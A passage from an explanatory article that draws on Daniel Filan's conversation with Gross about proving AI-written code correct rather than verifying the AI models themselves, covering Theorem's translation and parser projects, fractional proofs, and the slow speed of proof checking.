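Gross has moved towards proving things about what AI produces. When Filan asked whether it made more sense to target an AI or its outputs, Gross said it was definitely the outputs. He thinks the most critical systems should be as predictable as possible, so he would have a general language model write an ordinary program for the job instead of putting the model inside the system. The program would take less computation to run and be much easier to prove things about.

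Ordinary programs avoid most of the obstacles that large networks present. A programmer usually has a reason to think a loop will work, and one statement that holds at every step can cover a billion repetitions. The claim to be proved is also often easy to state. For example, a program that has been reorganised or translated into another language should do the same as the original. In its textbook project, Theorem used one definition of a correct translation for all 1,276 statements.

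The proofs are long, but people no longer have to write them. Gross (2026), in *Autotranslation of Logical Foundations from Rocq to Lean*, reports that the translation was about 60,000 lines long and the proof of its faithfulness about 720,000. In VentureBeat's *Theorem wants to stop AI-written bugs before they ship*, he recalls that his earlier work on verified encryption code took fifteen person-years. One of Theorem's customers had a 1,500-page specification for a parser, a program that reads structured data. Theorem condensed the specification into a few hundred executable lines, and its system wrote 16,000 lines of code and checked them against that version. The customer deployed the code without manual review.

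Alongside full proofs, Theorem uses "fractional proofs", which it describes as combining tests with partial analysis of the program to find rare bugs with much less testing. Full proofs of large programs remain slow to check. According to a June 2026 talk published by Lean (2026), one standard approach, which turns code and its specification into a list of statements to prove, "has not scaled so far" in proof assistants. Gross told Filan that one proof in his doctoral work would have taken more than 4,000 millennia to check with the obvious method. He blamed the proof assistants, which had received very little work on speed, and thought they could be made much faster.

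Ammann (2026) sets out a programme at ARIA, a British research funding agency, to close the gap between how fast AI writes software and how fast anyone can verify it. Metz (2026), in *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it*, reports that start-ups are working on the same problem.

Filan doubted that ordinary software could replace messier systems everywhere. He said aeroplanes still have pilots and airports still have controllers partly because nobody has written a program that does those jobs as well as people do. Gross acknowledged that some critical tasks might need a complicated system, which proofs would then have to cover. Verifying software also doesn't address much of what people worry about in AI. A proof that a parser loses no data doesn't depend on what the model that wrote the parser is like, so it can't establish how that model will behave when it gives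 advice or acts on its own.
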